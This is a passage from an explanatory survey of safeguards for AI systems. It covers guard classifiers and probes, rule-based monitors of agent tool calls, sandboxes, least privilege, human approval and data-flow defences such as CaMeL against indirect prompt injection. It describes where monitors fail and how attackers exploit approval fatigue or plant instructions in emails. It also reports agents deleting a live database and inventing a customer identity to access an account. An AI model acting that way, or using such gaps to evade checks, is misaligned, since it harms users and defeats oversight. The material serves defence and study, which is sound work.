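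The Qwen team tried to locate the token at which an unsafe answer becomes harmful. For each prefix of the answer (the text up to a given token), the team had several models write continuations. The token was a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Because models sometimes continue a harmless prefix in a harmful way, a separate judge model also had to find the prefix itself unsafe. The team labeled the first token that passed both tests, and every token after it, as unsafe. On 813 test answers, the classifier first flagged unsafe content in the same sentence as human annotators about 86% of the time. It was slower on text that included a model's intermediate reasoning, where it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

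A streaming classifier also avoids repeated work. The Qwen team compared one with an ordinary guard model that rereads the whole answer after every 32 new tokens. For a 960-token answer, the ordinary model runs 30 checks and, unless the software stores earlier results, processes 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 14,880 tokens. The streaming classifier processes each of the 960 tokens once.

Checking more often creates more chances for error. *NExT-Guard* (2026) explains that in tests of streaming guards, a single trigger at any point makes the whole answer count as unsafe. If each harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 1% chance of being cut off. The Qwen team reduces the risk by requiring two flagged tokens in a row.

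### What a cascade saves

The exchange classifier was more robust than the separate pair but also more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and escalates only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second classifiers on one exchange, and e is the share that the first escalates, the average cost is

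C = c₁ + e × c₂.

In the team's first cascade, c₁ was about one third of c₂, and the first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting c₂ to 1 gives C = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, so the cascade costs 43% as much as running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that cost.

The team actually reduced compute by more than this, because it also switched to newer models and more efficient software. The cascade needed 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Even without a first stage, the new second-stage classifier would have needed three times less. Multiplying that factor of three by the reduction calculated above gives almost 7 rather than 5.4, so the rounded figures must leave out some of the compute.

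A cascade refuses a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users. But harmful exchanges that the first stage misses never reach the second. If the first classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches only about 90%. The second stage of Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code raised the share of missed cases in the same way. To limit first-stage misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their stored attack examples.

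Under this formula, compute use could not fall below 0.333 even if the first classifier escalated nothing. To reduce it further, the team needed a first stage that used much less compute.

### Activation probes

The main model has already done most of the work that a cheap first stage needs. As it processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input instead of the text. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, the simplest type:

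pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b).

ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, with all layers joined together. W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b, which gives a score zₜ. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, to compare the computation needed by a probe and a separate guard model. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate guard would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

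A plain linear probe of this kind is too jumpy for streaming, because one token with an unusual activation can stop a harmless answer. The team therefore averages the score over the last M tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M.

A window of about 16 tokens worked best in their tests. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. Without averaging, the probability of harm at that token is over 99.9%. Averaging all 16 scores gives −1.375, which lowers the probability to 20%. A harmful passage should produce high scores for many tokens in a row, so its average stays high. Too long a window, however, dilutes those scores. In use, the team replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the software has to store only one number between tokens.

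The second change concerns the loss. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If a harmful and a harmless example share the same opening, a loss that treats all tokens equally pulls the prediction for that opening towards 50%, although there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token by its own score:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

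Both sums run over the scored tokens of the exchange. Here τ is the temperature, which is unrelated to the blocking threshold. A low temperature puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring tokens, while a high one makes the weights nearly equal. The team used τ = 1, so a token with an average score of 3 gets e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe can score the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to cut off the answer.

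In the team's tests, removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse, and removing both was worst. Using fewer layers also made it worse. On stored attack data, the finished probe did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

### Why a probe and a classifier miss different cases

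Combining two classifiers helps only if they tend to be wrong about different exchanges. If each misses 10% of attacks and they miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked attack attempts from least to most harmful. The probe and an external classifier agreed less on the ranking than two external classifiers did.

The likely reason is that the probe and the external classifiers use different information. An external classifier processes the words of the exchange and forms its own representation of them. The probe uses the representation that the main model formed while producing its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that an attacker can manipulate what a model says more easily than its internal state. The measured rankings are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. The two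 external classifiers may have agreed only because both were fine-tuned language models of the same general design. Still, the probe differed from them even though its training labels came from another of Anthropic's classifiers.

The team combines the two by averaging their scores. If a harmful exchange scores 3 on the probe and is wrongly scored −1 by the classifier, the equally weighted average is 1, which is still on the harmful side of zero. On the stored attacks, the probe and a small classifier together outperformed a pair of external classifiers that used more compute. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same data it used to measure the result, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are. Equal weights did almost as well, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on the choice of weights.

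### The finished system

In the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe on the main model scores every exchange as the answer appears. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The team ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about 8 times less than the first cascade's 0.433. This agrees with the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

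Their comparison of four systems sets the compute of the older design at 100.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system's extra compute is roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4, which makes the filter easy to leave on for all users.

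The progress on refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025 to 0.05%. But the first system in the table, a later implementation of the same basic design as the 2025 system, already refused only 0.073%. Compared with that, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Over a million exchanges, the final system would refuse about 500 and the first cascade about 360. The systems protected different Claude models at different times, so differences this small may come from the traffic. The figures also count every refusal, including any that were justified.

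Google DeepMind has put similar probes into its Gemini models. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that passes requests the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. This design avoids running the language model on obvious attacks. Anthropic's design checks every suspicious exchange a second time, which offers more protection when the probe wrongly gives a harmless exchange a high score.

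### Where classifiers fail

A classifier can enforce a policy only as precisely as the policy defines its categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that labels such as "cyber" and "self-harm" are too vague, because cyber topics come up in both attacks and defensive work, and self-harm comes up in both encouragement and requests for support. Qwen3Guard's category of "unethical acts" covers everything from threats to stereotypes, and reasonable people could disagree about what belongs in it. The Qwen team found such disagreements between public test sets. Qwen3Guard's strict mode agreed better with one set and its loose mode with another, so the same guard model can seem too lenient or too cautious depending on who wrote the labels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* left several open guards out of the comparison with its own models because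 their categories were too different.

A classifier may also lack the relevant category. None of Qwen3Guard's nine categories covers an airline refund that breaks company policy. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that the guard models they tested had no category for an agent that follows instructions planted in a tool result. They compared monitors by the probability that a random harmful case receives a higher score than a random harmless one. On these cases, that probability was 0.52 for monitors that judged the content of the conversation, barely better than chance, and 0.99 for monitors that judged what the agent was doing. For agents, it seems to matter a great deal whether the classifier is instructed to judge the words or the action.

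A classifier with a clear policy can still fail on text unlike its training data. In the Qwen team's tests, WildGuard scored 93.9 out of 100 on English prompts and 17.3 on Arabic ones, on a measure that combines precision and detection. Kramár and colleagues found an equally large failure on long inputs when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks, because a few harmful sentences hardly affect an average over so much text. Probes that used the highest score anywhere in the input tended to flag harmless text, and one flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. The version the team selected uses the highest average over any window of ten tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs. Training on long inputs also worked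 but cost 22 times as much.

That repair was possible because the team knew which unfamiliar inputs to expect. For new attacks, *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that updates itself. When its output check catches something that its input check missed, the system stores the prompt to compare with later ones. With an empty store, it detected 3% of attacks, and after an average of 90 hostile prompts, it detected 80%. It cannot learn from attacks that pass both checks.

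Harm spread over many requests is the hardest for classifiers to detect. If each request is harmless and only the combination is dangerous, a classifier that scores them separately has nothing to flag. A monitor that reads the whole history does better, but it also has to raise the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that opens when an agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one of their examples, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and one at message 71 would come too late.

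One study tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. When the harm was spread over several requests, the better monitors separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, with a score of 0.95. But all 17 were poor at raising the first alarm at the right time, so a monitor with a high detection score can still often act too early or too late. Users can also spread requests over separate conversations, and then even a complete record of one conversation is not enough to reveal the misuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that keeps a memory across conversations and found that it reduced misuse but still often failed to detect it.

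## Monitors that check each action against explicit rules

Many of an airline's rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. The words "cancel reservation A" don't show whether the agent made that check, so a classifier that scores only those words cannot enforce the rule. A runtime monitor keeps a trace, which is an ordered record of the agent's tool calls with their inputs and results. Before each new call runs, the monitor compares the trace and the proposed call with a set of specifications and blocks any call that would break one.

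### The cancellation rule as a formula

He and colleagues wrote the cancellation rule as a formula over the trace. In slightly simpler symbols, it is

∀ c ∈ Cancel. ∃ c′ ∈ NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ rid(c′) = rid(c) ∧ result(c′) = true.

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". Cancel is the set of cancellation calls in the trace, and NoFlown is the set of calls to the tool that checks for flown flights. The expression c′ ≺ c means that c′ came before c, and rid is the reservation number in a call. So before every cancellation, a check on the same reservation must have returned true.

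If a passenger holds reservations A and B and wants to cancel A, the monitor's verdict depends on which checks are already in the trace.

| Checks in the trace | Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true | Cancel A | Allowed | An earlier check on A succeeded |
| None | Cancel A | Blocked | There is no earlier check |
| B: true | Cancel A | Blocked | The check was on the wrong reservation |
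| A: false | Cancel A | Blocked | The passenger has flown part of A |

An agent could easily make the mistake shown in the third row when a customer has several bookings. A monitor that looked only at the order of tool names would miss it, because the agent did run a check before cancelling.

The monitor can keep a list of reservation numbers instead of searching the whole trace each time. It adds a number when a check on that reservation returns true, and allows a cancellation only if the reservation's number is on the list. This takes a few lines of code, which a person can inspect in full.

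However, the formula doesn't limit how old the check can be. If a check on A returns true on Monday and the passenger flies on Tuesday, the monitor will still allow a cancellation on Wednesday. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) mentions a benchmark for attacks that exploit this kind of gap between check and use. A developer could close most of the gap by deleting numbers from the list after a few minutes. The monitor also relies on the tool's answer, so it will allow a wrongful cancellation if the flight records are out of date.

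The monitor by He and colleagues also checks each tool's contract. A payment tool's contract, for example, may require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number as output. The monitor blocks a call with a negative amount. If a payment returns no confirmation number, the monitor aborts the run because the tool no longer behaves as described.

### What a monitor can enforce

The cancellation rule has the form "never X before Y", which makes it a safety property. A run breaks a safety property at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. For example, if the agent cancels A without checking it first, checking A afterwards doesn't help. A monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the run just before the unchecked cancellation.

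A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, for example, that every passenger who is owed a refund gets one. An unfinished run cannot break this rule, because the refund could still come later. The monitor therefore has no step at which to intervene, and stopping the run would prevent the refund.

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a program step by step, and can halt it but not change what it does, can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that a run breaks at a definite step. Such a monitor has to decide from the steps so far, so it lets a run finish only if it has accepted every beginning of that run, and it rejects a run at a particular step, whatever might have followed.

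Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. At the airline, an edit automaton could hold back a cancellation until the agent also requests the refund, then run both. If the agent never requests the refund, the cancellation never happens, so no customer is left without their money. This approach works poorly when the agent needs the result of the cancellation to write the refund request. The monitor could instead issue the refund itself, but then its rules would have to determine the amount and the account, which is a large part of the agent's job.

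A deadline is often simpler. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) replaces "Z must eventually happen" with "Z must happen within K steps". A counter starts at K when the obligation arises and goes down by one at each step until Z happens. If the counter runs out first, the agent has broken the rule at a definite step, so the new rule is a safety property. With a deadline for refunds, a monitor can refuse every other call when the deadline is near, but it still cannot make the agent request the refund.

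### Triggers, predicates and responses

Few developers write logical formulas. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language in which each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates and a response. The cancellation rule could look like this:

```
rule @check_before_cancelling
trigger cancel_reservation
check !no_flown_check_passed
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the monitor evaluate the rule. It can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. The predicates are yes-or-no tests written in ordinary code, and the exclamation mark means "not". Here the developer would write a short function, no_flown_check_passed, that searches the trace for a successful check on the same reservation.

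If all the predicates are true, AgentSpec carries out the rule's response, which can be to stop the run, ask the user, perform a preset action, or tell the model about the violation and let it plan a correction. The last option is the weakest because it relies on the same model that proposed the prohibited action. Under one of Wang and colleagues' own rules, AgentSpec asks the user to confirm any money transfer to someone outside the family.

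Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it carried out none of them, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which forbids pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of suitable objects, covered 96 of 250 hazardous scenarios. However, the team wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the result is good evidence that AgentSpec can express such rules but weak evidence that a developer would think of them in advance.

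The results were less clear-cut for an agent that writes and runs code. Given risky instructions, it tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of over 90%, which seems to exclude 58 programs in two categories where the agent had not written the flaw described in the instruction. They also inspected the 333 flagged programs, found 58 of them harmless and let those run. About one in six flags was therefore a false alarm, in a test that used only risky instructions.

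In a third test, the rules prevented violations in all eight simulated driving scenarios, although the driving software was not an LLM. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average for the code and household agents, whose runs lasted about 25 and 10 seconds, respectively.

Rules work best when they are specific to an application. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a test of generic monitoring rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. A company could hardly keep using a monitor that interrupted that many ordinary tasks.

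### From a blocked call to a permitted one

A monitor that only blocks calls leaves the agent to work out what to do instead. Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, also searches for a call that passes the check.

1. The developer writes the rules in a small language with predicates such as Before and After. The cancellation rule is a Before rule. It requires an earlier check that has the same reservation number and returned true.
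2. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic, the language of the formula above. A rule can also refer to the application's database, for example to require that a reservation belongs to the customer in the conversation.
3. When the model generates a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The solver looks for any way of continuing the trace that would satisfy every rule.
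4. If there is none, Agent-C discards the call before it runs and has the model generate another.
5. If several attempts fail, Agent-C substitutes a dummy call that changes nothing and adds an error message to the model's input.

Suppose the agent has checked B and proposes to cancel A. Any later check of A would come after the cancellation, so the solver finds no valid continuation and Agent-C discards the call. But under a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", Agent-C allows the file to be opened because the agent could still close it later. If the model then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C detects the missing step but can only end the run in an error state, so it cannot guarantee that the agent will close the file.

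The fourth step works best with open-weight models, because Agent-C can access the probability of every possible next token. It can then use constrained generation, which returns to the start of the tool call and makes the rejected choice less likely. The companies behind GPT-5 and Claude do not expose all these probabilities, so Agent-C prompts those models again for an entirely new response. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model that works with both methods, constrained generation completed 42.1% of retail tasks within the rules and prompting again completed 36.5%. Neither method broke a rule, and constrained generation used far fewer tokens.

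Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench and on 34 extra tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Agent-C raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. The completion figures are more informative, because the 100% largely follows from the design: the same policy rules determine which calls Agent-C discards and what counts as a violation. Completion rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on ordinary retail tasks and from 38.0% to 42.8% on ordinary airline tasks. Weighting these by the number of tasks gives 61% and 64%, so the published totals must use a different weighting, but the gain is between three and five points either way.

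Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent followed the policy, so a stricter agent can complete more tasks. An agent that cancels an eligible reservation without making the required check gets no credit. If Agent-C discards that cancellation and the model then makes the check, the task counts as a success.

### Predicting a violation

Blocking the forbidden call is early enough for the cancellation rule, since no harm occurs before the call runs. Physical tasks can require earlier action. ProbGuard gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If a monitor waits until the tenth minute, the robot may be too far away to get back in time.

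ProbGuard instead estimates the probability that a run will stay safe. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. From recorded runs, ProbGuard counts how often the robot moved from one state to another and calculates

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

P(j | i) is the probability that state j comes right after state i. The recordings contain nᵢⱼ moves from state i to state j and nᵢ moves out of state i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow state i. The added 1 keeps an accident that does not appear in the recordings from getting a probability of zero. If a state has 20 recorded moves and four possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets 1/24, or about 4%.

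The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the robot is outside the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, there is a 60% chance that it returns and turns the stove off, a 10% chance that it breaks the rule and a 30% chance that nothing changes. The probability p that it eventually breaks the rule satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.3p, so p is 1/7, or about 14%. The probability of staying safe is therefore about 86%, and ProbGuard intervenes if the developer has set the threshold for that probability at 90%.

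For LLM agents, ProbGuard usually intervenes by adding a warning to the model's prompt. The model can ignore the warning, so ProbGuard does not enforce safety in this mode. In household tests with GPT-4o-mini, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the agent's usual task completion. The strictest setting that halted the agent reduced it by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

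In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave up to 15.8 seconds of warning at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and up to 38.7 seconds at stricter thresholds. Warning times varied widely. In one red-light scenario, ProbGuard gave 15 seconds of warning at the strictest threshold and 0.01 seconds at the other two. Its developers learned each driving model from only 30 recorded runs, well below the number their theory requires for a guarantee on the estimates.

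### The verifier tax

The safe success rate (SSR) combines task completion and conformance. For n tasks,

SSR = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

Rᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i correctly and 0 otherwise. Vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule during the task and 0 otherwise. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and breaks a rule in 15 of those 40, its success rate is 40% and its safe success rate is 25%. The other 15% of tasks are unsafe successes.

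*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 2,970 τ-bench conversations with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one version, the agent's calls ran unchecked. In the other two, a verifier reviewed each call, and the policy rules were in its prompt in only one of them. The verifier was the same model as the agent, so it was an LLM judge rather than a monitor with fixed logic. When it rejected a call, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in a row, the last call ran anyway, though this happened in only 28 conversations.

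The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the calls that broke a rule, but in most settings the agent safely completed less than 5% of tasks. The 94% comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the retail setting, where the agent completed about a fifth of the tasks overall and less than 1% safely. Verification also increased token use by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, while Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocked actions and safe completions.

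Part of the gap arises because the 94% refers to individual calls, while a single missed violation makes the whole task unsafe. If an agent attempts ten violations in a task and the verifier has an independent 94% chance of catching each one, its chance of catching all ten is only 0.94¹⁰, or 54%.

The verifier also left a large gap in checking for made-up data. In 94% of its retail conversations, GPT-OSS-20B used made-up data, such as a customer or order number that it had never received. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give any identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. A verifier might well have allowed this, because its prompt required it to approve tools that search for a customer. Sah and colleagues suggest using code to check that every identifier in a call has already appeared in the session.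 This would be a safety property like the cancellation rule, but they did not test it.

The agents also often failed to complete tasks after a rejection. GPT-OSS-20B then completed only about a fifth of airline tasks, and GLM-4-9B completed 6% of retail tasks. There were exceptions. In one airline conversation, a passenger claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. The booking record showed that more than a day had passed, and the verifier rejected the refund. The agent explained the policy and transferred the passenger to a human, which was the correct outcome.

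Even so, blocking does not seem to be the main reason for the low scores. Conversations with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, and those with rejections alone succeeded 18.7%. The agents rarely succeeded safely even without a verifier (between 0% and 2.6% of the time), and adding one did little to change that. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating, partly because nobody has replicated it.

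Kamath and colleagues' results suggest that a better check can greatly improve safe success, even with a small model. The table gives conformance and safe success for Qwen3-8B on ordinary τ-bench tasks. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against a written policy.

| Guardrail | Retail: conformance / safe success | Airline: conformance / safe success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% / 11.3% | 34.7% / 12.0% |
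| DynaGuard | 69.2% / 7.2% | 65.8% / 16.8% |
| AgentSpec | 85.8% / 29.4% | 65.3% / 26.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% / 42.1% | 100% / 39.3% |

In retail, the LLM judge raised conformance but lowered safe success, which is roughly consistent with the verifier tax. Like the judge, AgentSpec only rejected calls and returned an error, yet safe success more than doubled in both domains. Agent-C, which has the model generate another call, did even better. Blocking therefore does not always cause the tax, which may depend mostly on how accurate the check is and how much it helps the agent find an alternative.

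The comparison with Sah and colleagues is loose, because the two groups used different models, simulated customers and definitions of a violation. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the rules for AgentSpec, a competitor to their own system. They say AgentSpec missed violations partly because its rules cannot refer to the application's data. But its predicates are ordinary code, so a developer could presumably have them query the database, and more careful rules might have narrowed the gap.

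Agent-C can find a compliant substitute only if one still exists. Suppose a passenger wants to switch flights, and the agent cancels the old reservation before discovering that the policy forbids the new booking. Agent-C can block the booking but cannot restore the old reservation. To avoid this, He and colleagues have the agent write a plan and verify it before the first call runs.

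## Sandboxes, permissions and data-flow limits

A runtime monitor can stop only the actions that its rules describe. Developers can also limit what any action can reach, so that even a model that fully follows an attacker's instructions can do little damage. If the key that PocketOS's coding agent found had covered only web domains, the agent could not have deleted the live database.

### Least privilege

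Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task needs. The airline agent needs to read and change the reservations of the customer in the conversation, so the application can issue it a credential that opens only that customer's records. If a message causes the model to request another customer's booking, the database rejects the request, even if nobody foresaw such a message. The credential does not protect the customer's own bookings from this kind of message.

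A short-lived credential also limits how long a thief or a misled agent can use it. If a key expires after 15 minutes, someone who finds it in a log a week later can't use it. That time limit would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

Spending limits cap losses of money or computing. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) note that some attackers just want to run up costs, for instance by making an agent take extra turns or call expensive tools. Suppose the airline's payment system refuses automatic refunds above $500 each and $20,000 a day in total. Even a wholly misled agent could then lose at most $20,000 a day. The limit on each refund alone would not be enough, because the agent could issue thousands of small ones.

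Red Hat describes a rule of thumb from Tim Kellogg that an agent may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. For example, an assistant that reads both strangers' emails and confidential files is fairly safe if it cannot send anything. The rule is easy to check, but it excludes assistants that can read email, open files and reply, which many people want.

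### Sandboxes

An agent that writes and runs its own code needs limits below the level of tool calls. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code built on operating system features. Commands can change files only in the current project folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program that connects to approved servers. The same limits apply to every program that a command starts, so a script cannot escape them by launching another script.

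The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without network isolation, a misled agent could send out the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, and that it could escape the sandbox and gain network access if files weren't isolated. Sandboxing also saves users work, and Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* reports that it cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests.

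The table shows what each limit guarantees if the model is wholly misled.

| Limit | What still holds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | Records outside its scope are out of reach | The agent misuses records inside it |
| Short-lived credential | The credential stops working when it expires | The agent does the damage before then |
| File isolation | Files outside the permitted folders stay intact | The agent corrupts files inside them |
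| Network isolation | Data goes only to approved servers | An approved server passes the data on |
| Spending limit | Losses stay under the cap | The agent wastes everything up to the cap |
| Human approval | The action waits for a person | The person approves it |

Every guarantee in the middle column depends on correct configuration. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any permitted network connection can leak whatever the agent can read. If the list of approved servers includes a site where anyone can open an account, an attacker can collect the data there.

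### Human approval

Developers often require a person's approval for steps that can't be undone, such as a payment or a public post. This works only if the person considers each request, and people seem to do so less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of code written by AI agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub's Copilot agent and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin, another coding agent. The agents' code may have improved, but the reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests they were approving out of habit.

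Many users stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, which avoids hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, allows everything in that script to run.

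An attacker can exploit this fatigue. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval systems with simulated people who sometimes made mistakes. An attacker who could send any number of requests always got one approved. Limiting the number of requests reduced the attacker's success rate to between 45% and 60%, though this figure depends on how error-prone the simulated people were.

Approvals that are each reasonable can also cause harm in combination. A manager might let an agent copy a salary file to a shared folder and, an hour later, let it give a supplier access to that folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the earlier steps and shows their combined effect.

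### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot change

A permission applies regardless of who prompted the action. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to summarise today's emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails is from a stranger who asks the assistant to forward a confidential salary file to an outside address. The assistant has permission to open files and send email because the employee uses it for both, so an ordinary agent may carry out the stranger's request. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection.

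Data-flow control tracks where information came from and restricts what it can influence. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a program that executes a plan line by line. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. CaMeL would handle the employee's request as follows.

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request but none of the emails. It writes a plan as a short program:

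```
emails = read_emails(today)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
send_email(manager, summary)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line. It stores the emails with a label that records their source and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The stranger's request may mislead this model, but its output can only become the value of "summary".
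4. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the summary's label against the policy for sending email. If the manager may read these emails, the summary goes out.

No line of the plan opens the salary file, and the emails cannot add one. Only trusted input determines which actions are possible, a property called control-flow integrity. It holds even if the attacker controls everything the quarantined model writes. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty or false.

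The labels matter more when the plan does include the file. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the salary file to the address in the finance director's latest email. If an attacker forged that email, the attacker controls the address, even though the assistant takes exactly the actions the employee wanted. The policy can prevent this by requiring every recipient to be one of the file's permitted readers. The interpreter then blocks the outside address.

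### FIDES: labels that follow the data

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan before it knows what the emails contain. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time and can adapt to what it finds. It gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. For data z derived from x and y,

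readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and z is trusted only if both x and y are. If the employee, the manager and the finance director may read the salary file, and the employee, the manager and a supplier may read an email, then only the employee and the manager may read a text based on both.

FIDES also labels the context, meaning all the text the planning model has received so far. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, so the context remains trusted. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model. It can also read the variable's contents, but then the whole context becomes untrusted.

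Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. A trusted-action policy allows a call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. A permitted-flow policy allows data to go out only if every recipient may read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let an agent send data if the call satisfies either policy. For the salary file, the two policies give four cases.

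| Context | Recipient | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Manager | Allowed | The call satisfies both policies |
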